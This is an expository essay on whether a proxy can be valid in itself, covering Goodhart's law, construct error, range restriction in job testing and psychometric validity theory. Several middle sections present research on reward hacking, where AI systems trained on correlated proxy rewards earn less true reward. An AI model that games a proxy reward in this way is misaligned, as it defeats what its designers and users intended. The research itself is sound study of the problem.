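# Whether a proxy can be valid in itself, or only over the states where it was checked

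## Proxies, goals and two explanations of failure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and universities use citation counts in place of good research. Sometimes a proxy fails, meaning that it rises while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. People tend to explain such failures in one of two ways. Some say the proxy worked until someone began to optimize it, and others say it never measured the goal at all. It is not obvious what fact would make one of these seemingly rival explanations true and the other false.

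### States, goals and proxies

A school district wants its pupils to learn. A *state* is one complete way the system could be. If the system is a single school, a state covers what each teacher taught this year, what each pupil now understands, who sat the test and who marked it. The *goal*, written G, is what the chooser wants, expressed as a function that gives each state a value. Here G(s) is the amount of learning in state s. The district cannot measure G(s) directly, so it uses the average score on a standardized test as its *proxy*, written M, which is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. M is also a function on states, and both functions have a value in every state, including states that have never occurred.

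The notation comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which describes a regulator who lacks the information to act on G and so acts on M. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) ≥ c, roughly as a district does when it closes every school scoring below 60. *Optimization pressure* is any selection or action aimed at high proxy values, and it changes how often each state occurs. Examples include closing low-scoring schools, paying teachers a bonus for high scores, and copying whatever the top-scoring schools do.

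John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that pursuing a goal directly, without a proxy, is often very difficult or impossible. Regulators, such as the district in its pursuit of learning, cannot observe most abstract goals or foresee all the consequences of an action, and they need something like a single scale to rank their options consistently.

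This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the claim that optimization changes which states occur. Suppose a school can be in only three states, and the district introduces a bonus for high scores.

| State of the school | Learning (G) | Test score (M) | Share of schools before the bonus | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teaching, no drilling | 40 | 40 | 50% | 10% |
| Good teaching, no drilling | 70 | 70 | 48% | 30% |
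| Drilling on test questions | 35 | 85 | 2% | 60% |

Before the bonus, the correlation between score and learning across schools is about 0.9. Afterwards it is about −0.4, the average score has risen from 55 to 76, and average learning has fallen from 54 to 46. Yet no entry in the G column or the M column has changed. Drilled schools had low learning and high scores all along, but there were very few of them before the bonus.

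Teaching to the test is a standard example in this literature, and John and colleagues give a general reason to expect such failures. A proxy's designer can consider only a finite set of environments, but countless others could arise, and in many of them the proxy and the goal may diverge. Even random change would therefore tend to weaken the relation between them. Optimization weakens it further by steering the system towards environments where high scores are easy to get.

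*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, treats a positive correlation between M and G in some reference distribution as limited evidence, because the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected G. But it denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the choices available to the optimizer, and the environment.

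### Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The remark became known as Goodhart's law, a term now applied to almost any metric that goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant define a *Goodhart effect* more narrowly, as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and its proxy to collapse. They divide these effects into four categories, which Garrabrant had introduced in a 2017 forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

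*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a proxy is usually the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a lot of noise. Height correlates with basketball ability, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6′3″.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves the system into states where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because it was only an approximation or because a different relation applies in those states. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.

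*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator's own intervention changes or bypasses the causal path that linked the proxy to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks raises the proxy M without adding to learning.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents with their own goals respond to the regulator's proxy in ways that ruin it. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and some residents bred rats to collect it.

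### Proxies that never tracked the goal

A relation between a proxy and a goal can collapse only if it existed. Garrabrant also assumes this in the original post, where the proxy is a quantity that someone has "observed to correlate" with the goal. A mathematics test made up of long word problems can be a bad proxy from the start in a district where many pupils are still learning the language of the test. Scores then follow reading ability and have little to do with mathematics, even in the first year, before any teacher knows of a bonus. This is not a Goodhart effect, because optimization has not destroyed any relation between scores and mathematical ability.

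This gap is the reason for proposing *construct error* as a further category alongside the four. Psychologists use "construct" to mean an unobservable trait that a test is supposed to measure. A proxy has construct error if, before any optimization pressure, it fails to track the goal across the states for which its users say or assume that it works. If the users of a mathematics test say and assume only that it works for fluent readers, its failure for other pupils is not construct error.

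John and colleagues originally defined "proxy failure" to cover only proxies that get worse because of optimization. In a commentary on their article, Kapeller and colleagues objected that proxies can fail without any such feedback. One of their examples is profit as a measure of how well a firm performs. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40 percent, but they receive manuscripts and peer review without paying for them, benefit from substantial indirect subsidies and collect monopoly rents on intellectual property. High profit in that industry is therefore a poor sign of performance, whether or not the pursuit of profit has made it a worse one. Another example is the number of a researcher's public appearances as a proxy for benefit to society, by which eugenicists would have scored highly in the 1920s, when they had huge audiences.

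John and colleagues largely accepted the point. Their reply separates "open" proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization process, from "closed" proxy failure, where optimizing the proxy makes it worse. Open failure is close to construct error but not identical to it, because their definition leaves out what the proxy's users claimed for it. Manheim's later work, *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), also allows for both kinds. Its list of causes of failure includes a measure that does not align well with the true goal and, separately, a formerly useful measure that lacks current validity.

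### Criticism of the four categories

The four-category classification is unfinished in more than one respect. Garrabrant wrote of "(at least) four" mechanisms, and forum critics have found the boundaries between the categories unclear.

The sharpest complaint, made in the forum reply *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, is that the regressional category is not Goodhart's law at all. If height and ability are imperfectly correlated, but taller players are still better on average all the way up, then choosing by height gives imperfect results, but height is no worse a measure than it was. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose M is G plus independent noise, and both G and the noise follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of G is then half of M across the whole range, so a regulator who knows the rule can go on using it. The correlation coefficient does usually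 fall among the selected cases, because their scores are bunched together. Whether anything has "collapsed" therefore depends on the statistic used, which the definition does not specify.

The same critic found "adversarial" too broad to be very useful, and noted that it refers to agents while regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical notions. It is hard to prove that categories defined in different vocabularies are exclusive or exhaustive, although the critic had more or less decided that nothing better was realistic. Manheim replied under the post that the 2018 paper had described the adversarial category as less clear than the others and in need of further work. Other forum readers have disagreed about where regressional Goodhart ends and extremal Goodhart begins. One of them placed regressional Goodhart within normal experience and thought extremal Goodhart was noticeable only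 beyond it.

Mateusz, writing up the ideas of a colleague at Convergence Analysis, proposes a more thorough revision. It traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of the causal relations between an intervention, a target and a measurement. The person intervening may have learned the wrong relation, the relation may have stopped holding before they acted, or their own intervention may have broken it. The first case looks a good deal like construct error. It counts as a Goodhart problem here because Mateusz defines a Goodhart failure more loosely, as a result that falls short of expectations and shows that one should have intervened differently. Whether construct error is a kind of Goodhart failure therefore depends partly on how one defines the term, but the definition doesn't settle whether there are two different kinds of failure.

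### Two explanations

Some years after the school district began paying the bonus, scores are at a record high, but the pupils know less than their predecessors did. The superintendent who introduced the test looks at the early correlation of 0.9 and concludes that the test worked until the district attached a bonus to it.

Research on AI systems that learn by trial and error often describes failure this way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the expected pattern, in which optimizing the proxy improves the true objective until the correlation between them breaks down, after which further optimization makes things worse. The paper shows that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, a proxy can show no sign of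 breaking down under weak optimization and then fail once the optimization is strong enough to reach a very different domain.

A critic of the test would say that it never measured the goal in this district. Samuelsson, in another commentary on John and colleagues, repeats the familiar complaint that standardized tests measure only some of the properties they are meant to measure. If that is right, the bonus gave teachers a reason to find an existing defect in the test, rather than damaging it, since 2 percent of schools were already scoring 85 with learning at 35 in the first year.

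The superintendent and the critic agree on every number in the table. The superintendent relies on how common each state was before the bonus, and the critic relies on the row for drilled schools. The superintendent's explanation does not seem to apply to the mathematics test full of word problems, since that test went wrong in ordinary schools that nobody had pushed. The two failures may differ in kind, or only in where the bad states lie and how soon somebody runs into them.

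John and colleagues show how easily a case can move from one kind of failure to the other. They first class poorly validated psychological tests as open failure, because the trait is hard to observe and the psychologist's wish to understand it does no damage. They then class the same tests as closed failure by taking the goal to be the communication of valid findings and letting researchers compete for space in journals. This changes the goal and who is pursuing what. A harder question arises when G and M stay fixed. Is there any fact about them that makes "it never measured the goal" true and "it worked until we pushed on it" false, or would people who stopped checking in different places use the two sentences to describe the same facts?

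## What it means for a proxy to be valid over a range

"The test is a valid measure of learning" is an incomplete statement. It leaves out which schools it covers, how common each kind of school is among them, and the standard for judging validity. A test score can follow learning closely by one standard and badly by another.

### States, probabilities and a criterion

A proxy M is *valid over a range* if it tracks the goal G, by a stated criterion, across a stated set or distribution of states. If the criterion is a correlation of at least 0.8, the school district's test was valid over the distribution of schools before the bonus for high scores, but not over the distribution afterwards. Both distributions cover the same three states, with different probabilities.

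Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how nearly the values of M and G fall along a straight line. Another criterion is agreement in ranking, which requires that if M ranks one state above another, G must not rank it below. A third is bounded error, which requires |M(s) − G(s)| ≤ c in every state s for a fixed tolerance c, and applies only if M and G share a unit. In their strict forms, ranking and bounded error don't depend on how probable each state is, so one very rare state can violate them. The drilled schools violated the ranking criterion from the start, because their students scored higher than those at the well-taught schools but learned less.

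Research on AI has produced an exact definition based on correlation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a *reward function* gives a score to each combination of a state and an action, and a *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. Designers often train the system on a proxy for the reward function they really want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a proxy because it seems to capture the true objective under some distribution of behaviour that they have in mind. A *base policy*, meaning the ordinary behaviour before optimization, supplies that distribution. Under their Definition 4.1, M is an *r-correlated proxy* with respect to a base policy if

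E[ (M(s,a) − M̄)/σ_M × (G(s,a) − Ḡ)/σ_G ] = r, with r > 0.

Here s is a state, a is an action, and E is the average over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them (with later visits counting for less). M̄ and Ḡ are the average proxy reward and average true reward under the base policy, and σ_M and σ_G are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two rewards under the base policy. For each state-action pair, it takes how many standard deviations each reward lies above or below its average, multiplies the two numbers, and then averages the products.

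A state that the base policy never visits does not affect r, so M and G can differ there by any amount. If no school had drilled its pupils before the bonus, the correlation in the school example would have been exactly 1, no matter how little drilled pupils would have learned. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage over some earlier work, which required bounded error in every state. They argue that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

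Many different goals can have the same correlation with a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this by training a policy to do as well as possible under whichever true reward function is worst for it, among all those with the required correlation.

Under the definitions Laidlaw and colleagues give, a reward function can be an r-correlated proxy and still be unsafe to optimize. Reward hacking occurs, by their Definition 4.2, when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

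### One pair of functions, every verdict

Suppose the district uses hours of homework as its proxy for learning. A school that sets x hours a week has a proxy value of M = x and, in this invented example, learning of G = x(10 − x). Learning rises to 25 at five hours, then falls to zero at ten, when the pupils are too tired to learn anything. The table assumes that schools are spread evenly over each range of hours.

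| Hours of homework | Correlation of M and G | Pairs of schools that M and G rank alike | Largest gap between M and G | Average learning | Learning where M is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.99 | 100% | 20 | 14.7 | 24 |
| 0–6 | 0.93 | 94% | 20.25 | 18.0 | 24 |
| 0–8 | 0.70 | 72% | 20.25 | 18.7 | 16 |
| 0–10 | 0 | 50% | 20.25 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 6–10 | −0.99 | 0% | 18 | 14.7 | 0 |

For hours spread evenly from a to b, the correlation is k/√(k² + w²/15), where k = 10 − (a + b) is the slope of G at the middle of the range and w = b − a is the width of the range. On 0–4 the slope is 6 and the width is 4, so the correlation is 6/√37.07, or about 0.99. On 6–10 the width is the same but the slope is −6, so the correlation is about −0.99. On 0–10 the slope at the middle is zero, so the correlation is zero.

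With the same two functions, homework hours can be anything from an almost perfect proxy for learning to an almost perfectly backwards one, depending on the range. So in this example, we can't say whether homework hours are a valid proxy without naming a range.

The table also shows how much the choice of criterion matters. With a tolerance of 19, bounded error would accept the range 6–10, where more homework always means less learning, and reject 0–4, where more homework always means more learning. This absurd result occurs because hours and learning have no common unit.

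A proxy that passes on correlation over a whole range can fail badly over part of it. The correlation is 0.93 over 0–6 hours, but −0.97 for the schools between five and six hours. This can't happen with strict ranking or bounded error, because if either holds over a whole range, it holds over every part of it.

The row for 0–8 is perhaps the most worrying. Most people who work with proxies would be pleased with its correlation of 0.70, but a school that raises its homework to the top of that range gets 16 units of learning, while the average school in the range gets 18.7. If the base policy is the even spread over 0–8, homework hours are a hackable proxy under Definition 4.2, even though no school has left the range where the correlation held.

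### Checked, tracking, claimed and reached

People who argue about a proxy often have different ranges in mind. The *checked range* is the set of states in which someone compared the proxy with the goal. Suppose a researcher compared homework with learning in schools that assigned up to four hours of homework, and found a correlation of 0.99.

The *tracking range* is the set of states over which the proxy follows the goal, whether or not anyone has checked them. Its extent depends on the criterion used. Starting from zero hours, it ends at five hours under strict ranking, or at about six and a half if a correlation of 0.9 is enough. The researcher's data don't show either limit.

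The *claimed range* is the set of states where the proxy's users say or assume it is valid. A superintendent who reads the research and announces, without qualification, that homework hours measure learning has claimed all of 0–10 hours. The *reached range* is the set of states that occur once people optimize the proxy. If the district pays schools for each hour of homework, the schools may all end up between six and ten hours.

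Here everyone's evidence came from states where the correlation was 0.99, but every school is now in a state where the correlation is −0.99. The unqualified announcement produces construct error because it claims validity beyond the range where M tracks G. The bonus then adds extremal Goodhart by pushing schools out of that range, while M and G stay the same.

### When the correlation falls and the relation stays the same

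A correlation can also drop even though the relation between proxy and goal hasn't changed. Suppose an employer tests applicants and hires the top 10 percent of scorers. If scores and later job performance are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 among all applicants, they correlate at only about 0.23 among those hired.

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among applicants, the correlation among those hired is ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)). Taking the top 10 percent makes u about 0.41, which gives the 0.23. The regression slope, the expected gain in performance for each additional point on the test, doesn't change, and neither does the scatter of performance around the regression line. The correlation falls because the people hired have similar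 scores, so that scatter accounts for a larger share of the differences in their performance.

The test has therefore lost more than half its validity if validity is measured by the correlation, but none if it is measured by the slope. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that range restriction doesn't distort regression coefficients if the employer selects directly on the test, or if the test has no measurement error. With homework hours, by contrast, the relation itself changes, from a positive slope to a negative one. A drop in the correlation alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

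### Whose scores count? The dispute in personnel selection

Employers want to know how well a test sorts applicants, but they can observe job performance only among the people they hired. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* credits the psychologist Cyril Burt with exposing the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging a selection examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. The usual remedy is to estimate the correlation between test scores and job performance among all applicants by applying the formula for range restriction in reverse. That requires knowing the spread of scores among applicants, which researchers often do not.

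In an influential 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at .51. The figure came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had studied in hundreds of workplaces. The test's average correlation with supervisors' ratings was .28. Hunter raised it to .36 to allow for noise in the ratings, and then to .51 to allow for range restriction. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues rejected the correction for range restriction in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and estimated the correlation at .31.

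Rejecting the range correction accounts for only part of the fall, since it takes the estimate back to .36. The rest comes from other data. Hunter's figure covered only jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues used the older studies of the test for all jobs and added a newer set of 264 studies and two meta-analyses from Europe.

Sackett and colleagues argue against the correction because the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire their employees. Any restriction was therefore *indirect*, meaning that the employers had selected on something else that correlated with the test. Indirect restriction is usually mild. If the real hiring method correlates at .5 with the test and the employer takes the top 30 percent, the spread of test scores falls only to .90 of its original size. Hunter had put the ratio at .67. To get a ratio that low, employers would have needed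 to hire on something almost identical to the test and turn away nearly everybody, which Sackett and colleagues find implausible.

*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of Hunter's data, reports that the spread among applicants is unknown for every study in the database, so any ratio is an estimate. Salgado and Moscoso went back to the original technical reports and got .77. In 2023, *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, adjusted this to .86, because applicants for a single job vary less than the workforce as a whole. The standard formula turns a correlation of .36 into about .50 with Hunter's ratio, .45 with Salgado and Moscoso's, and .41 with the adjusted one. The three calculations use the same workers, scores and ratings, and differ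 only in the estimated spread among applicants.

Oh and colleagues reply that lacking good information about applicants doesn't show that there was no restriction. They cite evidence that the ratio for cognitive tests is typically around .70. Where applicant information is missing, they would use norms for the national workforce, adjusted downwards. Sackett and colleagues say they also favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists.

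Both sides cite the same 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. In it, cognitive tests correlated with performance at .34 among existing employees, at .30 where researchers tested applicants but employers ignored the scores, and at .26 where employers used the scores to hire. Oh and colleagues stress that the first two figures are close. Sackett and colleagues stress the drop to .26, which one would expect if hiring by test score narrows the range of scores.

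Newer evidence mostly favours smaller corrections, but the argument continues. Fine (2025) compared 2,942 employees with 2,880 applicants at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference in the test's observed validity. Correcting the employees' figures would probably have overestimated the test's validity. However, the study covered only one assessment tool, and a ratio near 1 in two firms is weak evidence about firms that hire more selectively. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) attribute much of the overcorrection to the use of national norms. Rising education has made the applicants for any one occupation more alike, so these norms no longer describe them, and corrections are now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. The range that matters to employers has therefore changed over the decades. In 2025 several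 of the critics, including Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, argued jointly for the continued use of these tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Most people in this dispute want the correlation among applicants, because employers use the test on applicants, but they disagree about what those applicants were like. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* adds the complication that people select themselves before they apply, partly on their own view of their abilities. Schoen, another commentator on Sackett and colleagues, takes a more radical position, arguing that restriction is part of the real world and that corrections for it depart from that world. If employees are the population of interest, the correlation needs no correction.

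### From one state to all policies

A range can be so small that validity over it means nothing. If the range is a single state, M and G cannot rank states differently because there is only one, and their correlation is undefined because neither varies. A user can also satisfy any bound on error by adding a constant to M that makes it equal G in that state.

At the other extreme, one might ask for a proxy that is safe whatever the optimizer does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies whose expected returns the functions rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*. This definition applies the ranking criterion to policies instead of states.

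Unhackability is easy to satisfy on a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the repaired proxy. By construction, the second policy scores no lower than the reference policy on the proxy, and an earlier theorem in the paper ensures that it does no worse on the true reward. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only those two policies.

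Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns large sets of policies, namely those that contain an open subset, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Containing an open subset means roughly that one can slightly change the action probabilities of some policy in any direction without leaving the set. Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they put the policies in the same order, and a reward function is *trivial* on the set if every policy in it gets the same expected return. Under the theorem, if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial there, they are equivalent there.

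A proxy that is unhackable over all policies must therefore either rank every policy as the goal does or treat all policies as equally good, unless the goal itself is trivial. The paper's abstract states this more loosely, mentioning only the case where one reward function is constant. The same result holds for the set of policies with near-optimal return and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open subsets.

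This is because a policy's expected return is a linear function of its visit counts. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. When two linear functions do not point in the same direction, some small move always raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that move.

In a slightly extended version of one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. The proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or not, it has eight policies, and the proxy never ranks two of them in the opposite order to the owner. If the robot can also act at random, it has more policies. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, is worth 0.6 to the owner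 and 0.6 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen for certain is worth 1.5 to the owner but only 0.5 on the proxy. The proxy ranks these two policies in the opposite order to the owner, so the pair of reward functions is hackable over the larger set, even though it was unhackable over the original eight policies.

A proxy that ranks every state correctly can still fail this test. Suppose three states have G values of 0, 1 and 10 and M values of 0, 1.5 and 2, so M ranks them in the right order. A 50/50 gamble between the worst and best states has an average G of 5 and an average M of 1, while getting the middle state for certain gives a G of 1 and an M of 1.5. Choosing by the proxy would therefore select the middle state, although the gamble is better for the goal.

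Unhackable proxies are easier to find over finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial second reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest counterexample to the original theorem is a set of two policies, one of which scores higher under the first reward function. A second reward function is equivalent to the first if it ranks the policies the same way, hackable if it reverses the ranking, and trivial if it scores them equally.

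Laidlaw and colleagues think unhackability is clearly too restrictive as a definition of a good proxy, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their own definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even when the only offending behaviour is one that no optimizer would find, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair is hackable. By the theorem, almost no proxy is safe to optimize if nothing limits the policies, so a user who wants a guarantee has to limit the policies or the optimization, or settle for a weaker criterion.

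### A weak claim and a strong claim

Two claims about validity are easily confused. The *weak claim* is that anyone who judges whether a proxy is valid assumes a range, whether or not they state it. The *strong claim* is that no one range is the correct one for judging a proxy.

The homework example supports the weak claim about as well as an example can. The obvious objection is a proxy such as M = 2G + 3, which puts all states in the right order and correlates perfectly with the goal G over any range where G varies. Its users can call it valid without naming a range, but only because it is valid over every such range. They still need to name a criterion, because the same proxy fails if the criterion is bounded error and G can grow without limit.

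The strong claim doesn't follow, because even if a verdict on validity needs a range, some ranges may still be better choices than others. Every speed is relative to something, but a driver still cares mainly about speed relative to the road. Similarly, personnel psychologists have a good reason to choose applicants over employees as the range, and Laidlaw and colleagues have a reason to choose the base policy, since it is the behaviour designers had in mind when they chose the proxy.

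A defender of the strong claim can answer that these reasons come from what people want to do with a proxy, not from M and G themselves. An employer deciding whom to promote would care about current employees, and could use the uncorrected correlation from the same data. But if purposes do not count, the strong claim lets anyone defend homework as a measure of learning by picking 0–4 hours, or condemn it by picking 6–10.

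## The dispute in measurement theory over unconditional validity

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a test's validity depends on its intended use. Some say that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores and how they use those scores. Others hold that a test either measures an attribute or doesn't, regardless of its intended use.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

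Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out to explain its chief innovation, *construct validity*, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists had often judged a test by its correlation with a *criterion*, an outcome the tester wants to predict, such as success in a job. For traits like anxiety, no single outcome is an adequate criterion. A psychologist who says a test measures anxiety therefore has to defend that interpretation with many kinds of evidence.

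In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat over bad marks. The scores also correlate at .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, and hardly at all with their career aims. These results make it fairly safe to drop the ambition interpretation and keep the anxiety one, although both concern the same test scores. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, quotes their remark that one validates a principle for making inferences, not a test.

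Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity in 1989 as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he faults the older approach for neglecting the social consequences of using a test. The professional bodies now define validity similarly. The 2014 edition of their *Standards*, quoted in Petersen's *Validity*, defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

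On this view, the same scores can need very different support for different uses. Hathcoat gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Checking the questions against the syllabus may be enough to treat the scores as a record of what students learned in a course, but treating them as a sign of statistical aptitude, or using them to place students in academic programmes, would require much stronger evidence. Similarly, a school district that had shown its test could identify pupils who need extra lessons would still have to make a separate case for basing teachers' pay on it.

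### Validity as a property of tests

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, reject most of this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This causal condition does not involve interpretations, uses or consequences.

Borsboom (2017), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the case at greater length, partly with a joke test whose only item is "write down a number between 70 and 130". One could interpret the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and the evidence supports this well, since the scores don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. That interpretation is valid even though the test obviously isn't, so the validity of an interpretation must differ from the validity of a test. A defender of the older view could reply that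 it was only ever about interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is valid exactly when it is true, so the word "valid" adds nothing to "true".

Borsboom also rejects correlation as a criterion for validity. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning can correlate perfectly, because both depend on how violent the discharge is and how far away it happens. Someone who records the thunder can predict the lightning but has measured only thunder. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. If a set of rods are all the same length, a metre stick's readings do not correlate with length, because neither varies, but the stick still measures length. The causal condition gives the right answer in all three cases. It requires the attribute to affect the score, and it can hold even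 when the attribute does not vary, as with the rods, because the readings would differ if the lengths did.

The causal condition excludes many useful proxies. A quantity that causes the goal, or only shares a cause with it, is not a valid measure of the goal, however closely the two move together. In the invented homework example, hours of homework affect learning and learning does not affect the hours, so homework fails the condition over every range, including 0–4 hours, where the correlation is 0.99. That result doesn't help a district that wants to know how much homework it can set before learning falls.

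Many philosophers are more lenient. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) notes that some accept happiness questionnaires as possible measures of well-being even though they think the answers and well-being are linked only by a common cause.

The requirement that the attribute exist also excludes many measures. Researchers often compute socioeconomic status as a weighted sum of salary, education and neighbourhood. Status doesn't cause those numbers, because researchers construct it from them. Borsboom calls this indexing, and regards the choice of components as a matter of convention and usefulness. Many goals seem to be constructed the same way. If a district wants good schools, and by "good" it means some mixture of learning, safety and attendance, the causal condition probably doesn't apply to a proxy for that mixture.

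The causal condition also rests on a choice about what "measuring" means. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh define a test as valid if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. They then show that whether that statement is true depends on the theory of measurement. One theory requires the numbers to preserve observed relations between people, and IQ tests fail it because two people with different answers can get the same score. Another reduces measurement to correlation, under which every test measures nearly everything to some extent. The three concluded, to their own surprise, that the meaning of validity is partly a matter of choice. Borsboom has since rejected that conclusion, but adopting the causal condition still requires choosing a theory of measurement.

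### Validity and validation

Part of this dispute comes from using one word for both *validity*, which concerns what is true of an instrument, and *validation*, which is the work of finding that out. Larroulet Philippi compares the difference, roughly, to that between a true belief and a justified one. On that reading, Messick's definition describes validation. The range of states over which a proxy tracks its target is therefore a matter of validity, while the range over which it has been checked is a matter of validation.

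Evidence for validity can extend well beyond the first comparison. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people came to trust the mercury thermometer. At first the only standard was touch, and mercury rose when things felt hotter. Then people found that different observers agreed on the readings, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Finally, physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands when it gets hotter. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. They also had other good reasons to believe the thermometer at the melting point of lead, where nobody had compared it with touch.

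Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of proxy failure to validation itself in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues. Psychologists cannot directly observe whether a test measures a trait, so they use other evidence as a proxy for validity. Some of that evidence is easy to produce and read, such as a single statistic showing that the test's items correlate with one another. Evidence that requires a theory of the trait is harder to obtain. Higgins and colleagues use the term *proxy pruning* for keeping the easy evidence and neglecting the rest. Researchers who do this can accept scores as valid that the neglected evidence might have led them to reject.

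Their example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social cognition used in many countries and clinical groups. Researchers usually add up the item scores and compare the totals between populations. But studies of several language versions have found that the items fit a single underlying trait poorly, and one study found that the structure of the scores can vary between ethnic and linguistic groups within one country. In a meta-analysis, half the estimates of the test's internal consistency fell below the conventional minimum. People have therefore claimed validity for the test over a much wider range of populations than their evidence covers, although these findings don't prove that it fails in any particular group.

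### Thermometers below freezing and scales abroad

Larroulet Philippi accepts, for the sake of argument, that the attribute exists and that validity is causal, then asks whether a causal account can make validity *unconditional*, meaning independent of the context in which people use the instrument.

A change in temperature changes a mercury thermometer's reading only above about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and within the limits of the glass. A causal claim such as "temperature causes the readings" therefore needs a scope, and the causal condition does not specify one. If temperature had to affect the readings in every circumstance, mercury thermometers would be invalid, and nobody believes they are.

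Psychologists treat their own instruments in much the same way. If an anxiety scale has been validated in France, they investigate whether it is also valid in Chile, and not just because the questions have to be translated. Intelligence tests are a simpler case, since their scores may not respond to intelligence at all among people who cannot read.

Larroulet Philippi concludes that a judgement of validity always assumes a *background context*, meaning a population in a given situation. This is the weak claim about ranges, stated in causal terms. Borsboom more or less grants it, writing that validity should not vary between populations, except that the attribute may causally affect the scores in some populations but not in others. This large exception covers the frozen thermometer. It also covers the mathematics test full of word problems, if mathematical ability makes no difference to the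 scores of pupils who cannot yet read the questions.

### How strong the causal link must be

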